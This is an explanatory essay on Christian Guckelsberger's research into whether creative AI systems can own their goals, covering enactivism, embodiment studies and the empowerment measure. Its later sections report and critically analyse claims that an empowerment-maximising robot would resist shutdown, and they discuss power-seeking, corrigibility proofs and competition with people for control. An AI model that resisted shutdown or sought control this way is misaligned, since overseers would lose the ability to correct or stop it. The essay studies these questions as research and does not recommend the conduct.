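# Christian Guckelsberger on the autonomy, responsibility and ethics of creative AI systems

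## Why does Guckelsberger say that creative software cannot explain why it creates?

Christian Guckelsberger is a computer scientist and art historian who wants to build machines that are creative "in their own right". He has been an assistant professor in creative technologies at Aalto University in Finland since 2022, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists degrees in both subjects from the University of Mainz. According to Aalto University's *Teaching creativity to computers*, an exchange year in Glasgow got him interested in whether computers could be autonomously creative. His doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (2020), examined one possible ingredient of such creativity, the drive to do something for its own sake.

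Guckelsberger works in computational creativity, which Colton and Wiggins, in *Computational Creativity* (2012), defined as the study and engineering of systems that take on "particular responsibilities" and so behave in ways that "unbiased observers would deem to be creative". By responsibilities they meant tasks such as judging one's own output or inventing a new way to produce it, which most people would not credit to a tool like Photoshop. They specified unbiased observers because people tend to credit the programmer or the user, believing that machines can't possibly be creative. Software can meet this definition without having a purpose of its own, as long as unbiased observers would call its behaviour creative.

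Guckelsberger's argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "autonomy" in this literature. The first is working without instruction, which comes in degrees. Berns, Broad and colleagues (2021) use the word this way in *Automating Generative Deep Learning for Artistic Purposes*, a paper Guckelsberger co-wrote, when they describe automation as granting a system "more creative autonomy". The second is having goals that arise from one's own concerns and not from a designer's. A program could work without instruction for years and still have no goals of this kind. *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* (2019) comes close to this second meaning when it suggests that truly autonomous software might have to choose to make art without a programmer having told it to.

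Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, set a fairly demanding standard for creative autonomy. A system must judge a work without consulting anyone while judging, and change its own standards without anyone telling it when or how. Neither the judgements nor the changes may be purely random. Jennings sketched a program that might meet this standard by interacting with many critics and having something like pride. It would remember its past successes, and if a critic it had learned from changed their mind, it would form its own standards to keep its opinion of its old work from falling too far. But it would protect that opinion only because Jennings designed it to.

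### The interrogation

In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity* (2017), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton describe a thought experiment based on such questions. Members of the public, researchers and expert critics interrogate a state-of-the-art creative system and then judge whether it is creative. The system can converse without limit and explain anything it does. Unlike the machine in Alan Turing's test, it must always tell the truth.

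Stipulating that the software can converse without limit rules out the objection that it has reasons but lacks the words for them. Requiring it to tell the truth rules out invented backstories. In earlier work on "framing", the commentary a program supplies about its own art, the commentary did not have to be accurate.

Their example is The Painting Fool, Colton's long-running attempt to write software that people will one day take seriously as an artist. One version made collages from newspaper articles by extracting key phrases and searching for matching photographs. For an exhibition called "You Can't Know my Mind", it painted visitors' portraits and wrote a commentary on each.

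Suppose a visitor asks a painting program why it painted her portrait that way. It could truthfully reply that it had been reading a newspaper article, which it used to simulate a mood, and that the mood drove its artistic choices. If she kept asking why, it could say that its programmer told it to read the newspaper to give it an interesting backstory, and that it needs a backstory to appear more creative.

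The authors call this a circularity, since the software does creative things for the sake of seeming creative. It is also an exit. By the second answer the reasons have stopped being the software's and become Colton's, and they never come back. (Colton is a co-author, so the paper is partly a critique of his own program.)

The authors extend the argument from one program to the whole field by examining what a goal is in this kind of software. Usually it is a value function, a procedure that scores possible actions or finished works. A designer chooses the procedure, typically with a particular sort of artefact in mind, so the program's purpose derives from the purpose of the poems or portraits it produces. Software that is creative in its own right would need motivations that come from its own "genuine concern", and the authors doubted that any existing system had them. They find the same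 thought in Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything", reading "pretensions" as motivations. Lovelace more likely meant that the machine makes no claim to originate anything, but the argument doesn't depend on her remark.

They also make the stronger claim that software which only manipulates symbols could never pass, however many layers of reasons a programmer gave it. They rely on John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding them. If the symbols mean nothing to the program, no goal written in them can mean anything to it either. Philosophers have disputed Searle's argument ever since. A reader who rejects it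 can still use the interrogation without the stronger claim, because the interrogation only examines where a system's reasons lead.

### Preferences, bodies and curiosity

One response is to give the program its own reasons to cite. In *Generating Code For Expressing Simple Preferences*, Cook and Colton (2015) noticed that creative programs make many small decisions at random or by a designer's rules, and that audiences resent both. One member of the public angrily wrote "AI, or just basic random number generation?" after reading a program's explanation for its choice of music.

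Their system evolves short pieces of code. Each piece takes two objects and returns −1, 0 or 1 to show which one it ranks higher, if either. Half of its fitness score depends on whether its choice stays the same when the two objects swap places. A quarter depends on how often it ranks one object above the other, and the last quarter on whether its rankings are transitive (if it ranks A over B and B over C, it should rank A over C). None of these measures rewards a particular taste. One evolved function ranks colours with more red higher. Another ranks poisonous monsters higher, and a prototype video game used it to choose the enemies for a level.

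A painting program with such a function could truthfully say that it chose a warm tone because it prefers red, and that nobody told it to prefer red. That gives it one more honest answer than The Painting Fool had. But an evolutionary search happened to produce this preference, and Cook and Colton had set up that search to reward consistency because they wanted preferences that observers would find defensible. Asking why therefore still leads back to the designers, one step later. Cook and Colton hoped only that their method might withstand "limited interrogation".

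Giving the system a body helps in a different way. Hoffman and Weinberg's *Gesture-based Human-Robot Jazz Improvisation* presents Shimon, a marimba-playing robot, as continuously adapting its improvisation to a human musician while both play. Its software treats music as a series of physical gestures, so the robot's build shapes what it plays and the designers dictate less of the result. A body also keeps a robot in contact with changes around it, but doesn't determine which changes matter to it. Shimon's designers decided that by hard-coding the goal of supporting the human player, which is why it follows the pianist. Guckelsberger and colleagues say that the robot fails once its partner departs from the expected protocol.

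Curiosity looks more promising, because a curious person seems to need no further reason. Psychologists call a person intrinsically motivated when she does something for the satisfaction of doing it, as when a child stacks blocks for fun, and extrinsically motivated when she does it for a separate result, such as pay or praise. Guckelsberger's thesis starts from the complaint that most creative software is extrinsically motivated, which he thinks limits both its creativity and its autonomy. Programmers can approximate intrinsic motivation by making an agent's reward depend only on its own history of sensing and acting.

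Curious Whispers, a society of small mobile robots, does this with tunes. In *Accomplice*, Saunders and Gemeinboeck describe the second version. Each robot composes simple songs, listens to the others, and performs the songs it rates as interesting. It can close a plastic hood over itself to rehearse, and visitors can join in with a three-button synthesiser. In the original model, a robot rates a tune as interesting when it differs moderately from what the robot has heard before, so exact copies and wholly strange tunes both score badly. If no neighbour's tune scores well enough, the robot makes up its own.

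A Curious Whispers robot writes a new song when the songs around it are too familiar. It avoids familiar songs because someone else decided that it should be curious. Saunders and Gemeinboeck write that the robots in *Accomplice*, a related installation, "are programmed to be curious". Guckelsberger and colleagues ask why a given agent should seek out new stimuli at all "instead of hiding in a dark room". As far as they can tell, nothing good or bad happens to a Curious Whispers robot as a result of the tunes it hears. So although Guckelsberger has made intrinsic motivation the centre of his research, he does not think that moving the reward inside the machine with a curiosity formula is enough for goal ownership.

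### The same questions for present-day systems

Present-day image generators, which the 2017 paper does not discuss, illustrate the problem. A generator might put snow behind a fox because the prompt mentioned winter and winter goes with snow in its training pictures. It follows the prompt because its developers trained it to make pictures that match prompts and please users. As with The Painting Fool, asking why soon leads to reasons outside the machine. Guckelsberger made a similar point in a 2023 interview for Aalto University's *Ask a scientist*. He said that curiosity drives much of human creativity, whereas most creative AI "is built to optimise a separate goal", such as output that people find appealing.

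AI agents are a harder case, because they do so much without instruction. An agent runs a language model in a loop, and on each pass the model takes in the user's request, the latest result from the outside world and a summary of the steps so far, then chooses what to do next. Some agents write their own tools. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, nonetheless judge that such agents are "not intrinsically motivated and work only on external inputs". Greater skill does not change this. They mention a new formula in theoretical physics that the model GPT-5.2 derived, but it was presumably looking for a formula because people had given it the problem.

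A chatbot would answer at length if asked why it creates, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about why people make things. It could give a moving account of its love of foxes in snow, but under the truth rule that account is worthless unless something in the system corresponds to it.

### Would a person do any better?

Guckelsberger and colleagues do not object to calling existing software creative. They treat creativity as an essentially contested concept, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for a concept whose proper use people will keep disputing. They expect most of their imagined judges to call a system creative if its work is novel and valuable, and they consider it "fair" that observers in field studies have already done so. They defend the judge who keeps asking "why?" and then decides that the system is not creative. Nobody has run the interrogation,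 so their forecast of how the judges would split is a guess, though they can point to earlier research that found intentionality among the factors in how people perceive creative systems. A judge who rejects the software at the fourth "why?" but never asks a painter the same questions would show the bias that Colton and Wiggins wanted to exclude.

If we keep asking a human painter why she paints, her reasons also lead to things outside her. She paints because she loves colour, and she loves colour because her mother took her to museums and because evolution gave her ancestors eyes that could pick out ripe fruit. If this means her goal is not her own, then nobody has goals of their own, and the argument excludes people as well as software.

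Guckelsberger and his co-authors accept that human values come from a whole network of other people, but say that the goals of symbolic software come *exclusively* from others and do not reside in the system. Jennings similarly argued that human creativity is "clearly autonomous" even though it grows out of social life, and that no single critic can easily steer a creator who has many. This reply is less convincing now. If the number of influences were what counted, a language model, which learns from the writing of millions of people, would have a stronger claim to its goals than a hermit has to his.

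A better reply, though still not quite right, is that evolution has no purposes. The story about ripe fruit explains how the painter came to love colour, but it doesn't identify anyone else whose purposes she serves by painting, whereas The Painting Fool's answers lead back to a man's intentions.

 

Having no designer behind a goal seems neither necessary nor sufficient for owning it. Some parents drill a child on the violin to satisfy their own ambition, yet the grown violinist may still own her music. The preference for red came out of a partly random search in which nobody intended red, but that alone hardly makes it the program's own concern.

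The remaining question is whether the agent has anything at stake now. Evolution gave people hunger, but a person who ignores it starves, whereas The Painting Fool loses nothing by painting a bad portrait. On this reply, ownership depends on whom a goal serves and much less on where it came from. That weakens the interrogation as a test, because "my programmer told me to" only identifies where a goal came from. The human painter doesn't obviously meet this standard, since she could give up painting and live. This reply is the closest to the view of Guckelsberger and colleagues, who tie ownership to a being's need to keep itself in existence and admit that a large explanatory gap separates that need from human art.

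## What would make a machine's goals its own?

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton base their answer on living things. A bacterium must keep taking in food and repairing its membrane or it soon dies, while a stone can last a thousand years without doing anything. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought living things differ from stones and most machines because they have to act to go on existing and might fail at any moment.

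Because the bacterium can fail, some things in the river are good for it and others are bad. Thompson (2011) explains that bacteria swim towards sucrose because it is food for them and more of it is better than less. Sucrose is food only for a body that can use it, so it has no value for the stone. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as it matters to one kind of creature.

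These ideas come together in enactivism, the theory that living beings make sense of the world by acting in it. Autopoietic enactivists tie meaning to a creature's need to keep itself in existence. "Autopoiesis" means self-production, and the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the word to describe how a cell makes the parts that in turn produce it. For example, a bacterium's membrane contains the chemical reactions that rebuild it. Varela later generalised the idea beyond chemistry as organisational closure, in which a network of processes produces and sustains itself as a unit when it would otherwise fall apart.

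Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned this into two conditions for artificial agents. The first is constitutive autonomy, which they define as "generating its own systemic identity at some level of description". A bacterium meets this condition because it builds and repairs itself, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner is built in a factory and its cleaning does nothing to maintain its body.

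With closure alone, a bacterium either holds together or it doesn't, so it can't be better or worse off while it lives. Ezequiel Di Paolo addressed this by pointing out that a living thing can undergo a range of changes without dying. The edge of that range is its boundary of viability. Froese and Ziemke's second condition, adaptivity, is the capacity to detect a drift towards that boundary and to slow or reverse it. A swimming bacterium, for example, alternates straight runs with random tumbles. It tumbles less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so on the whole it moves towards food. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem added to the basic metabolism and partly decoupled from it.

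The vacuum cleaner shows why one condition is not enough. It returns to its dock when its battery runs low, which looks like adaptivity. But a flat battery leaves it intact, and it will work again even if no one charges it until next year, so a low charge is bad only because its engineers wanted clean floors.

Guckelsberger and colleagues say that a system must meet both conditions to act on purposes of its own, but warn that meeting them might not be enough. Even the first has been hard to meet. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) write in *The Problem of Meaning* that engineers have struggled to design machines that physically produce themselves, so some researchers aim for "sensorimotor autonomy" instead. They try to build robots whose patterns of sensing and moving keep themselves going, much as habits do. If those patterns stopped, such a robot would lose a way of behaving, but its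 body might survive.

This looser version fits people better, because a painter who gave up painting would lose an activity that has sustained itself for years and shaped who she is. The problem is that nail-biting also sustains itself, though few nail-biters would call it one of their goals.

### From staying alive to being creative

People usually call something creative when it is new and valuable. Researchers who wanted to apply the word to nature tended to drop the requirement of value. Oliver Bown's "generative creativity", for instance, covers any new pattern, whether or not it benefits the system that produced it. The enactive conditions reintroduce value, because a change in the bacterium is good or bad for the bacterium itself. Guckelsberger and colleagues root this value "in utility alone", so it does not yet include beauty or interest.

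Novelty is harder to explain, so Guckelsberger and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of creativity. In autopoietic creativity, a system actively changes its own structure to stay in existence. A bacterium in a world where nothing ever disturbed it would still have to rebuild itself, but it could repeat the same cycle forever, and someone who knew its starting state could predict every change. The researchers accept that no such creature exists, but use the example to show that self-maintenance alone needn't produce anything new.

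Real bacteria face disturbances such as toxins and famines. Adaptive creativity is responding to such disturbances in ways that are both new and good for the system's survival. A response is new if the system has never met the disturbance before, or if it treats a familiar one differently. The authors claim that any agent satisfying both of Froese and Ziemke's conditions *must* be creative in this sense, because a changing world produces more disturbances than a designer could prepare for. Building in a defence against each would require ever more machinery, which would consume energy and material and so make the agent easier to kill. The agent therefore has to respond flexibly.

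This conclusion is stronger than the argument allows. The bacterium already copes with countless patterns of sugar it has never met by using the same tumbling rule every time, so its behaviour isn't new even when the situation is. If a new situation were enough for novelty, a thermostat would do something novel on the hottest day on record. The authors say they only mean what Margaret Boden called p-creativity, which requires novelty only to the individual, but the tumbling rule isn't new to the bacterium either.

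An agent also doesn't have to survive everything, because Di Paolo's definition requires it to regulate itself only "in some circumstances". A creature would still be adaptive if its fixed responses handled the usual disturbances and it died of the others, and many bacteria seem to live this way. So self-maintenance doesn't guarantee creativity, but it does make improvising worthwhile. It also gives a sense in which a new behaviour can be valuable to the agent itself and not only to someone watching.

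This is still far from painting a portrait. The authors hypothesise that an agent which kept responding creatively would move well away from its viability boundary. It might then change its body or its surroundings, or join with others, and more complex creativity might follow. They call this climbing the "creativity ladder" and leave the theory and the experiments to later work. They suggest that the goal driving such an agent could be empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence what it later senses.

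### Creativity that people might miss

If value depends on what a body needs, an agent with a very different body will value very different things. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this gap embodiment distance. People judge art with human eyes and human needs, so they may misjudge the work of a non-human agent that has its own goals, or see no value in it. Another agent of the same type might prize the same work. In that case, a machine would create for its own reasons but, unlike The Painting Fool, would not succeed with visitors.

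A judge would have to take the agent's point of view to avoid this mistake, and the authors don't know whether that is possible. Thomas Nagel argued that people can't know what it is like to be a bat, but engineers can at least look inside an artificial agent to see how it evaluates its surroundings. The authors also draw on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that human-like thinking in a machine would need a human-like body. If he is right, an agent built from the bottom up might become creative without ever making anything that people recognise as art.

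All this was theory, with little evidence to test it against. For *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (2021), Guckelsberger, Kantosalo and colleagues searched the proceedings of the field's main conference from 2010 to 2020 and found 99 papers that used some form of the word "embodiment". More than half used it only as a metaphor, as when an algorithm "embodies" a value. The team analysed 36 papers in depth and sorted them by the kind of body involved, such as virtual, physical or animal-like. Only four concerned what they call organismic embodiment, in which a body maintains itself as a cell does. Three of those were about human beings, and the only one about machines was the 2017 paper itself.

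The reviewers found no study with generalisable evidence on how a body affects a machine's creativity or people's opinion of that creativity. They still write that their analysis "supports the hypothesis" that a body affects both. This support is weak, because most of what they collected was other researchers' reasoning and experience. They may also have missed relevant robots, since they searched for a word that many roboticists don't use.

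### Does a robot's body change how creative it seems?

In *How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?*, Linkola, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2022) worked out how to run the missing experiment on whether a machine's body affects how creative people think it is. A different body might make different art, so the experimenter has to change only the body and keep the creative process the same. The experimenter should also vary whether people see the finished work, the work taking shape, or the machine making it.

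Guckelsberger's group then ran the experiment with drawings. In *From Product to Producer*, Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues (2025) compared a pen plotter, which is a plain mechanical frame, with a white robot arm that moves somewhat like a limb. They used a preliminary study with 30 people to choose still lifes of similar creativity, each showing an artificial plant, a toy animal and two pieces of artificial fruit. In the main study, 60 people rated creativity from 0 to 100, using their own understanding of the word.

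Each person first rated two finished drawings, one from each machine. They then watched two videos, filmed from below a transparent table to show the lines appearing but not the robot. Finally, the experimenters removed a screen and each robot drew live. They told participants that the robots were drawing what they saw through a camera. In fact, a human artist had made all the drawings and the robots were copying them from a script. Only two participants voiced even vague suspicions.

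| What people saw | Plotter | Robot arm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing only | 49.5 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| Drawing and video of the lines | 53.7 | 51.9 | 52.8 |
| Drawing, lines and robot | 59.9 | 57.2 | 58.5 |

Average ratings rose by about ten points from the first stage to the last, and the effect of seeing more was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The body made no significant difference (p = 0.059). Although that result was close to the threshold, it doesn't support the researchers' prediction that a difference would appear only once people could see the robots. The plotter was already slightly ahead when people saw only paper, and the test of the prediction itself was far from significant (p = 0.954). People rated the arm as more lifelike and more likeable, but not as more creative.

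Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so some or all of the ten-point rise might have come from people getting used to the task. Pennanen and colleagues chose the fixed order deliberately, because a person who has watched the robot can't then judge the drawing as if they hadn't.

Two other experiments on machines' bodies had similar results. Moruzzi (2022) asked people to imagine a painter that was either software or a robot arm. They rated the arm slightly less creative, but the difference was not significant. In *Human-Robot Creative Interactions (HRCI)*, Sandoval, Sosa and colleagues (2022) had a small humanoid robot tell stories. Its movements affected how animate and likeable people found it, but had no significant main effect on participants' scores.

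This is only weak evidence against embodiment distance as the 2017 paper describes it, because that idea concerns agents whose needs, and therefore values, differ from ours. The plotter and the arm have no needs, and the drawings came from a human artist with ordinary human taste. The experiment tested the looser idea that a machine seems more creative if its body is more like ours, and both of the bodies it compared are very unlike a human's. Linkola and colleagues had already noted that an experiment with a self-maintaining body might be hard to fit into a sensible time frame.

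### Must a purpose come from self-preservation?

In *A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation*, a survey of story-writing programs, Botelho (2021) mentions a different route to intention that he had proposed with three colleagues. A program could work out which goals would have caused its behaviour if it had been acting on purpose, and then adopt those goals. People sometimes do something similar. A woman who has doodled on napkins for years may realise that she wants to be an illustrator, and the goal is hers even though her survival doesn't depend on it.

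An enactivist could reply that she already cared about things before she adopted the goal, whereas the program has only stored one more instruction, as Botelho's group designed it to do. The reply seems right about a simple program. It shows that adopting a goal requires some earlier concern, but not that the concern must be about staying in existence.

*Living systems* raises a more basic objection from within autopoietic theory, that the dynamics between an organism and its environment don't justify talk of purposes at all. If a bacterium's chemistry ran differently, the bacterium would dissolve, but it is a further claim that dissolving would be *bad for* it. Kiverstein and colleagues make that claim, holding that the difference between good and bad is built into the way an organism is organised and doesn't depend on an observer. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this,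 since both sides expect the bacterium to swim towards the sugar. If the critics are right, a machine could meet both of Froese and Ziemke's conditions and still, like the bacterium, have no purposes.

Creativity may not need intention. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, conclude that theorists should abandon intentional agency as a necessary condition of creativity. They propose replacing it with "creative ability", which a system has if it is organised so that it can produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. Knowing someone's intentions helps us infer this ability, but other evidence will do. They argue that if a black box kept producing masterpieces, we would call it creative even if it couldn't tell us what it had intended. They also cite the growing use of the phrase "creative AI" in books and news, but admit that some of those writers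 may be denying that creative AI exists.

Pearson and colleagues argue against requiring *conscious* intention, a requirement the 2017 paper doesn't make. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton also say they want to widen what counts as creative, and they make self-maintenance a condition only for creating with intentions of one's own. Pearson and colleagues cite them as agreeing that a system need only be built to pursue goals. That understates the 2017 paper's requirement, since a robot vacuum cleaner pursues goals but would fail its test. The two papers do disagree about how much a machine's answers matter when a judge keeps asking "why?". On the 2026 account, a machine with a good enough record counts as creative whatever it answers. That account better describes how people use the word "creative", but it leaves open whether the machine's goals are its own.

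### Can software have anything at stake?

*On the Machine Condition and its Creative Expression* (Colton, Pease et al., 2020), which Guckelsberger co-wrote, proposes that machines make art about their own existence. Colton and colleagues think a machine can have "life experiences" worth expressing without being alive or conscious. In their example, someone in a public place spills coffee on a laptop that is running an art program, and the laptop shuts down. When the program next runs, it detects that it is on a desktop computer and that its code has come from a repository, slightly changed. It could later make a picture about this.

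Such a picture would be more honest than a computer's poem about childbirth, and it might help people understand an unfamiliar kind of thing. It wouldn't give the program goals of its own, and the authors say that no existing system has the intentional autonomy that philosophers ask for. In their example, the coffee ruined the laptop but the program carried on from a copy, which shows how little software has to lose. They warn against treating the deletion of code as a machine's version of death.

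Guckelsberger's papers differ on whether a simulated creature could have goals of its own. In 2017 he and his co-authors applied their model to simulated agents as well as robots, and looked forward to exploring creativity in simulations "even beyond the laws of the physical world". In the 2021 review, Guckelsberger and colleagues don't discuss this earlier position, but they reserve organismic embodiment for physical systems because only physical forces "pose a real threat" to a system's organisation.

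The later position fits Jonas better. Kiverstein and colleagues describe a simulated bacterium that learned to steer as real ones do. If it fails to find food, a number in a computer's memory changes, and the researcher can restore the number and start again. The computer is physical, but nothing the simulated bacterium does keeps it running.

On the stricter view, the same is true of a language model on a server, however capable it becomes. An AI agent that had to earn money for its own hosting would be a little closer to the bacterium's situation, though anyone with a copy of its files could restart it.

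## What are the risks of a machine that acts on its own goals?

Guckelsberger suggests empowerment as a goal that a machine might have of its own. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could influence what it later senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a drive that an animal or robot could follow when it has no specific task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, compare it to why people like owning a corkscrew even when they have no wine to open. A machine built to keep its options open may also have a reason to stop people from turning it off.

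Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016), give this formula:

E(sₜ) = max over p(aₜ) of I(Sₜ₊₁; Aₜ)

Here sₜ is the agent's present state, Aₜ is its next action and Sₜ₊₁ is what its sensors will then register. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the action provides about the sensor reading. It equals the uncertainty about the next reading minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. This value depends on p(aₜ), the probability that the agent picks each action, and empowerment is the highest value that any such distribution gives. The agent needn't pick its actions that way, because empowerment measures only what it could do.

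For example, an agent on a grid might be able to move in four directions or stay put. It always knows which square it is on, and its moves always work as intended, except that a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Its empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares it could end up on.

| Agent's situation | Squares after one step | Empowerment (bits) | Squares after two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
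|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximised empowerment would move from the corner into open space. Its empowerment would be zero if its sensors failed or if every action had a random result, because its choices would then make no difference that it could detect.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, add that such an agent might prefer to stand at the top of a cliff, because jumping would be an extra option there. It wouldn't jump if it expected the fall to break it, and it would stay back from the edge if its footing were unreliable.

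Depending on the details of the measure, an agent could avoid a doorway or choose to stand in it. In one of Guckelsberger's game experiments, an agent that looked two steps ahead gave a narrow corridor a low score. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) instead bases the measure on how quickly an agent can reach future states, which gives gaps in walls a high score.

### Would it resist being switched off?

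Guckelsberger and Salge use empowerment to locate the viability boundary, the point past which a living thing dies. A being that needs a continuing supply of energy and materials can obtain them only while it can act on the world and sense the results. At zero empowerment it lacks this ability, so it will eventually fall apart and can't recover without outside help. They conclude that zero empowerment marks the boundary, even for an agent that is still internally intact.

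Guckelsberger and Salge think a robot that is turned off always has zero empowerment, since nothing it does will turn it back on. A robot maintaining its empowerment, they write, "would try to hinder an external force from shutting it down". They offer this as a point in favour of using empowerment to measure whether a robot can keep itself going. Battery charge is a poor measure of this, since a robot can be off with a full battery. They treat resistance to shutdown as a property of the model, and don't ask whether people should be able to shut such a robot down or what it might do to people who try.

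The inference also assumes that the robot can foresee being switched off and act to prevent it. Suppose an engineer needs ten seconds to cross a lab and reach the robot's switch. If the robot predicts only three seconds ahead, it will carry on as normal until she is almost there. It also has to predict that her hand on the switch will end its control, and it needs an action that would change the outcome, such as rolling away or, if it has an arm, blocking her hand.

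Even a robot that predicts all this may have no reason to avoid being switched off. If it looked a week ahead and expected her to restart it in the morning, its actions later in the week would still affect what it sensed, so by the formula its empowerment would stay well above zero. The claim that being off means zero empowerment holds only if nobody restarts the robot within the period it looks ahead. Existing agents rarely look that far ahead, because the calculation grows rapidly with each extra step.

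Simulations support the milder version of the prediction. Salge and Polani modelled a robot with a safety mechanism that turns it off whenever it comes too close to a person. The robot's empowerment fell to zero when it was that close, so a robot guided by empowerment would keep its distance. Even this avoidance would fail one of the conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which requires that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances.

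*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines an argument by Turner and colleagues that, for many different goals, agents would tend to avoid shutdown because being off closes off their options. Those agents would stay on as a means to something else, whereas for an empowerment maximiser staying on is very nearly the goal itself. Empowerment can't fall below zero, so an agent that cared only about its own empowerment could never prefer being off to any alternative.

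*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that maximises a single reward and gets zero for being off can't meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across a broad class of environments. It proposes giving the agent several separate rewards and ranking safety above the task.

A different remedy is to make the agent unsure what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes the off-switch game, in which an agent tries to serve a person's interests without knowing exactly what they are. The agent accepts shutdown because the request is evidence that stopping is best. Such evidence is irrelevant to an empowerment maximiser, because its score doesn't depend on what the engineer wants.

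None of this shows that the robot would harm anyone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* criticises Turner and colleagues on this point, because they suggest "without extended argument" that an agent avoiding shutdown would go on to accumulate resources. Salge and Polani supply a small part of the missing argument. In their simulation, the robot loses control of its own position exactly where the person gains it, and they describe control over anything shared as a limited resource. An empowerment maximiser would therefore compete with people for control of things they both use, but how far it would go depends on what it can do and foresee.

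### Has the designer supplied the goal again?

If the engineer asked the robot why it rolled away, it could truthfully say that it was keeping its options open. If she then asked why it wanted to keep them open, it would have to say that someone programmed it to maximise empowerment. The programmed curiosity of the Curious Whispers robots seems to have the same problem.

Guckelsberger and Salge respond by distinguishing two ways to build an agent. In the "synthetic" approach, a designer writes empowerment into the agent as its value function. In "second-order engineering", the designer only creates an environment in which a self-maintaining agent might emerge, with internal processes that act as if they were maximising empowerment. The designer then uses the empowerment formula to choose a promising environment instead of writing it into the agent.

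They admit that empowerment isn't truly emergent in the first approach, but they consider it "sufficiently intrinsic". An agent can calculate it from its own actions and sensor readings, using the same formula for any body and without reference to a particular task. Empowerment is therefore much less tailored than an order to support a pianist, but it is still an order, and its generality doesn't make it the robot's own goal.

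The second approach answers the objection better, but Guckelsberger and Salge describe such an agent without building one. They concede that empowerment maximisation "will not, of itself, bring about such a precarious existence". A robot vacuum cleaner that used the formula, for example, would still have nothing to lose. They also acknowledge assuming a boundary between the agent and its world without showing that the agent maintains it. Given these concessions, their conclusion that empowerment-driven agents are autopoietic seems too strong.

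Whether the objection succeeds hardly matters for safety, because a robot with the formula programmed in and nothing at stake would roll away from the engineer just as readily as one that had goals of its own. She could then correct the first robot by editing the formula or adding an exception, but if the second robot's drive had emerged from many interacting processes, there might be no single line of code to change.

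### Helpers and adversaries

An agent can also take account of another agent's empowerment. In coupled empowerment maximisation, it scores each action by a weighted sum of its own expected empowerment, the other agent's expected empowerment, and transfer empowerment. In Guckelsberger's games, transfer empowerment measures how much the first agent could influence what the other senses, which keeps the first agent close enough to affect the other.

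In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton tried this on a computer-controlled companion in a simple dungeon game. They gave the player's empowerment a weight of 0.5, the companion's own 0.2 and transfer empowerment 0.3. Without rules written for any of these behaviours, the companion shot enemies that threatened the player, followed the player through corridors it would otherwise have avoided, and mostly kept out of the way.

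The researchers had to fix two problems, however. With a two-step lookahead, the companion didn't protect a player who had more than a couple of health points, because losing health in this game has no effect on what a character can do until it dies. The researchers made injured characters' actions fail more often, so that an injury lowered empowerment at once. The companion also kept out of the player's line of fire, because it assumed she was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. They fixed this with a "trust" rule, which makes the companion ignore any player move that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment to zero.

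Salge and Polani suggest using the trust rule on real robots. The rule would remove a robot's reason to avoid an engineer who might switch it off, but only by making the robot wrong about what she might do.

The weights mattered most when enemies threatened both characters. If the player would survive the first shot, the companion saved itself before rescuing her. If she had one health point left, it sacrificed itself.

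Two years later, *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) made the weight on the player's empowerment negative. The same method then produced enemies, and different weights produced different types, which the researchers describe as ranging from opportunists to "super-villains". An enemy does the same calculation as a helpful agent, working out how many options each of its actions would leave the player, but picks the action that leaves her with the fewest rather than the most.

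Hindering someone can be good for them, as when a teacher makes a student paint with only one brush. Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), imagine a drawing program that shows its human partner the canvas in greyscale to make her practise painting in greys. They call such antagonism positive if it is temporary and benefits the person in the long run, and negative if it is permanent. But they expect a machine to have trouble judging when to stop, so they suggest minimising the partner's empowerment as a shortcut. This shortcut is worrying because, on their own account, antagonism is positive only if the restriction is eventually lifted.

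### Could the same measure make robots safe?

Salge and Polani hope that three kinds of empowerment can stand in for Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. To protect people, the robot maximises their empowerment. To stay responsive to them, it maximises how much people's actions can influence what it senses. Its own empowerment gives it a reason to preserve itself. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but can't hurt the robot, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam.

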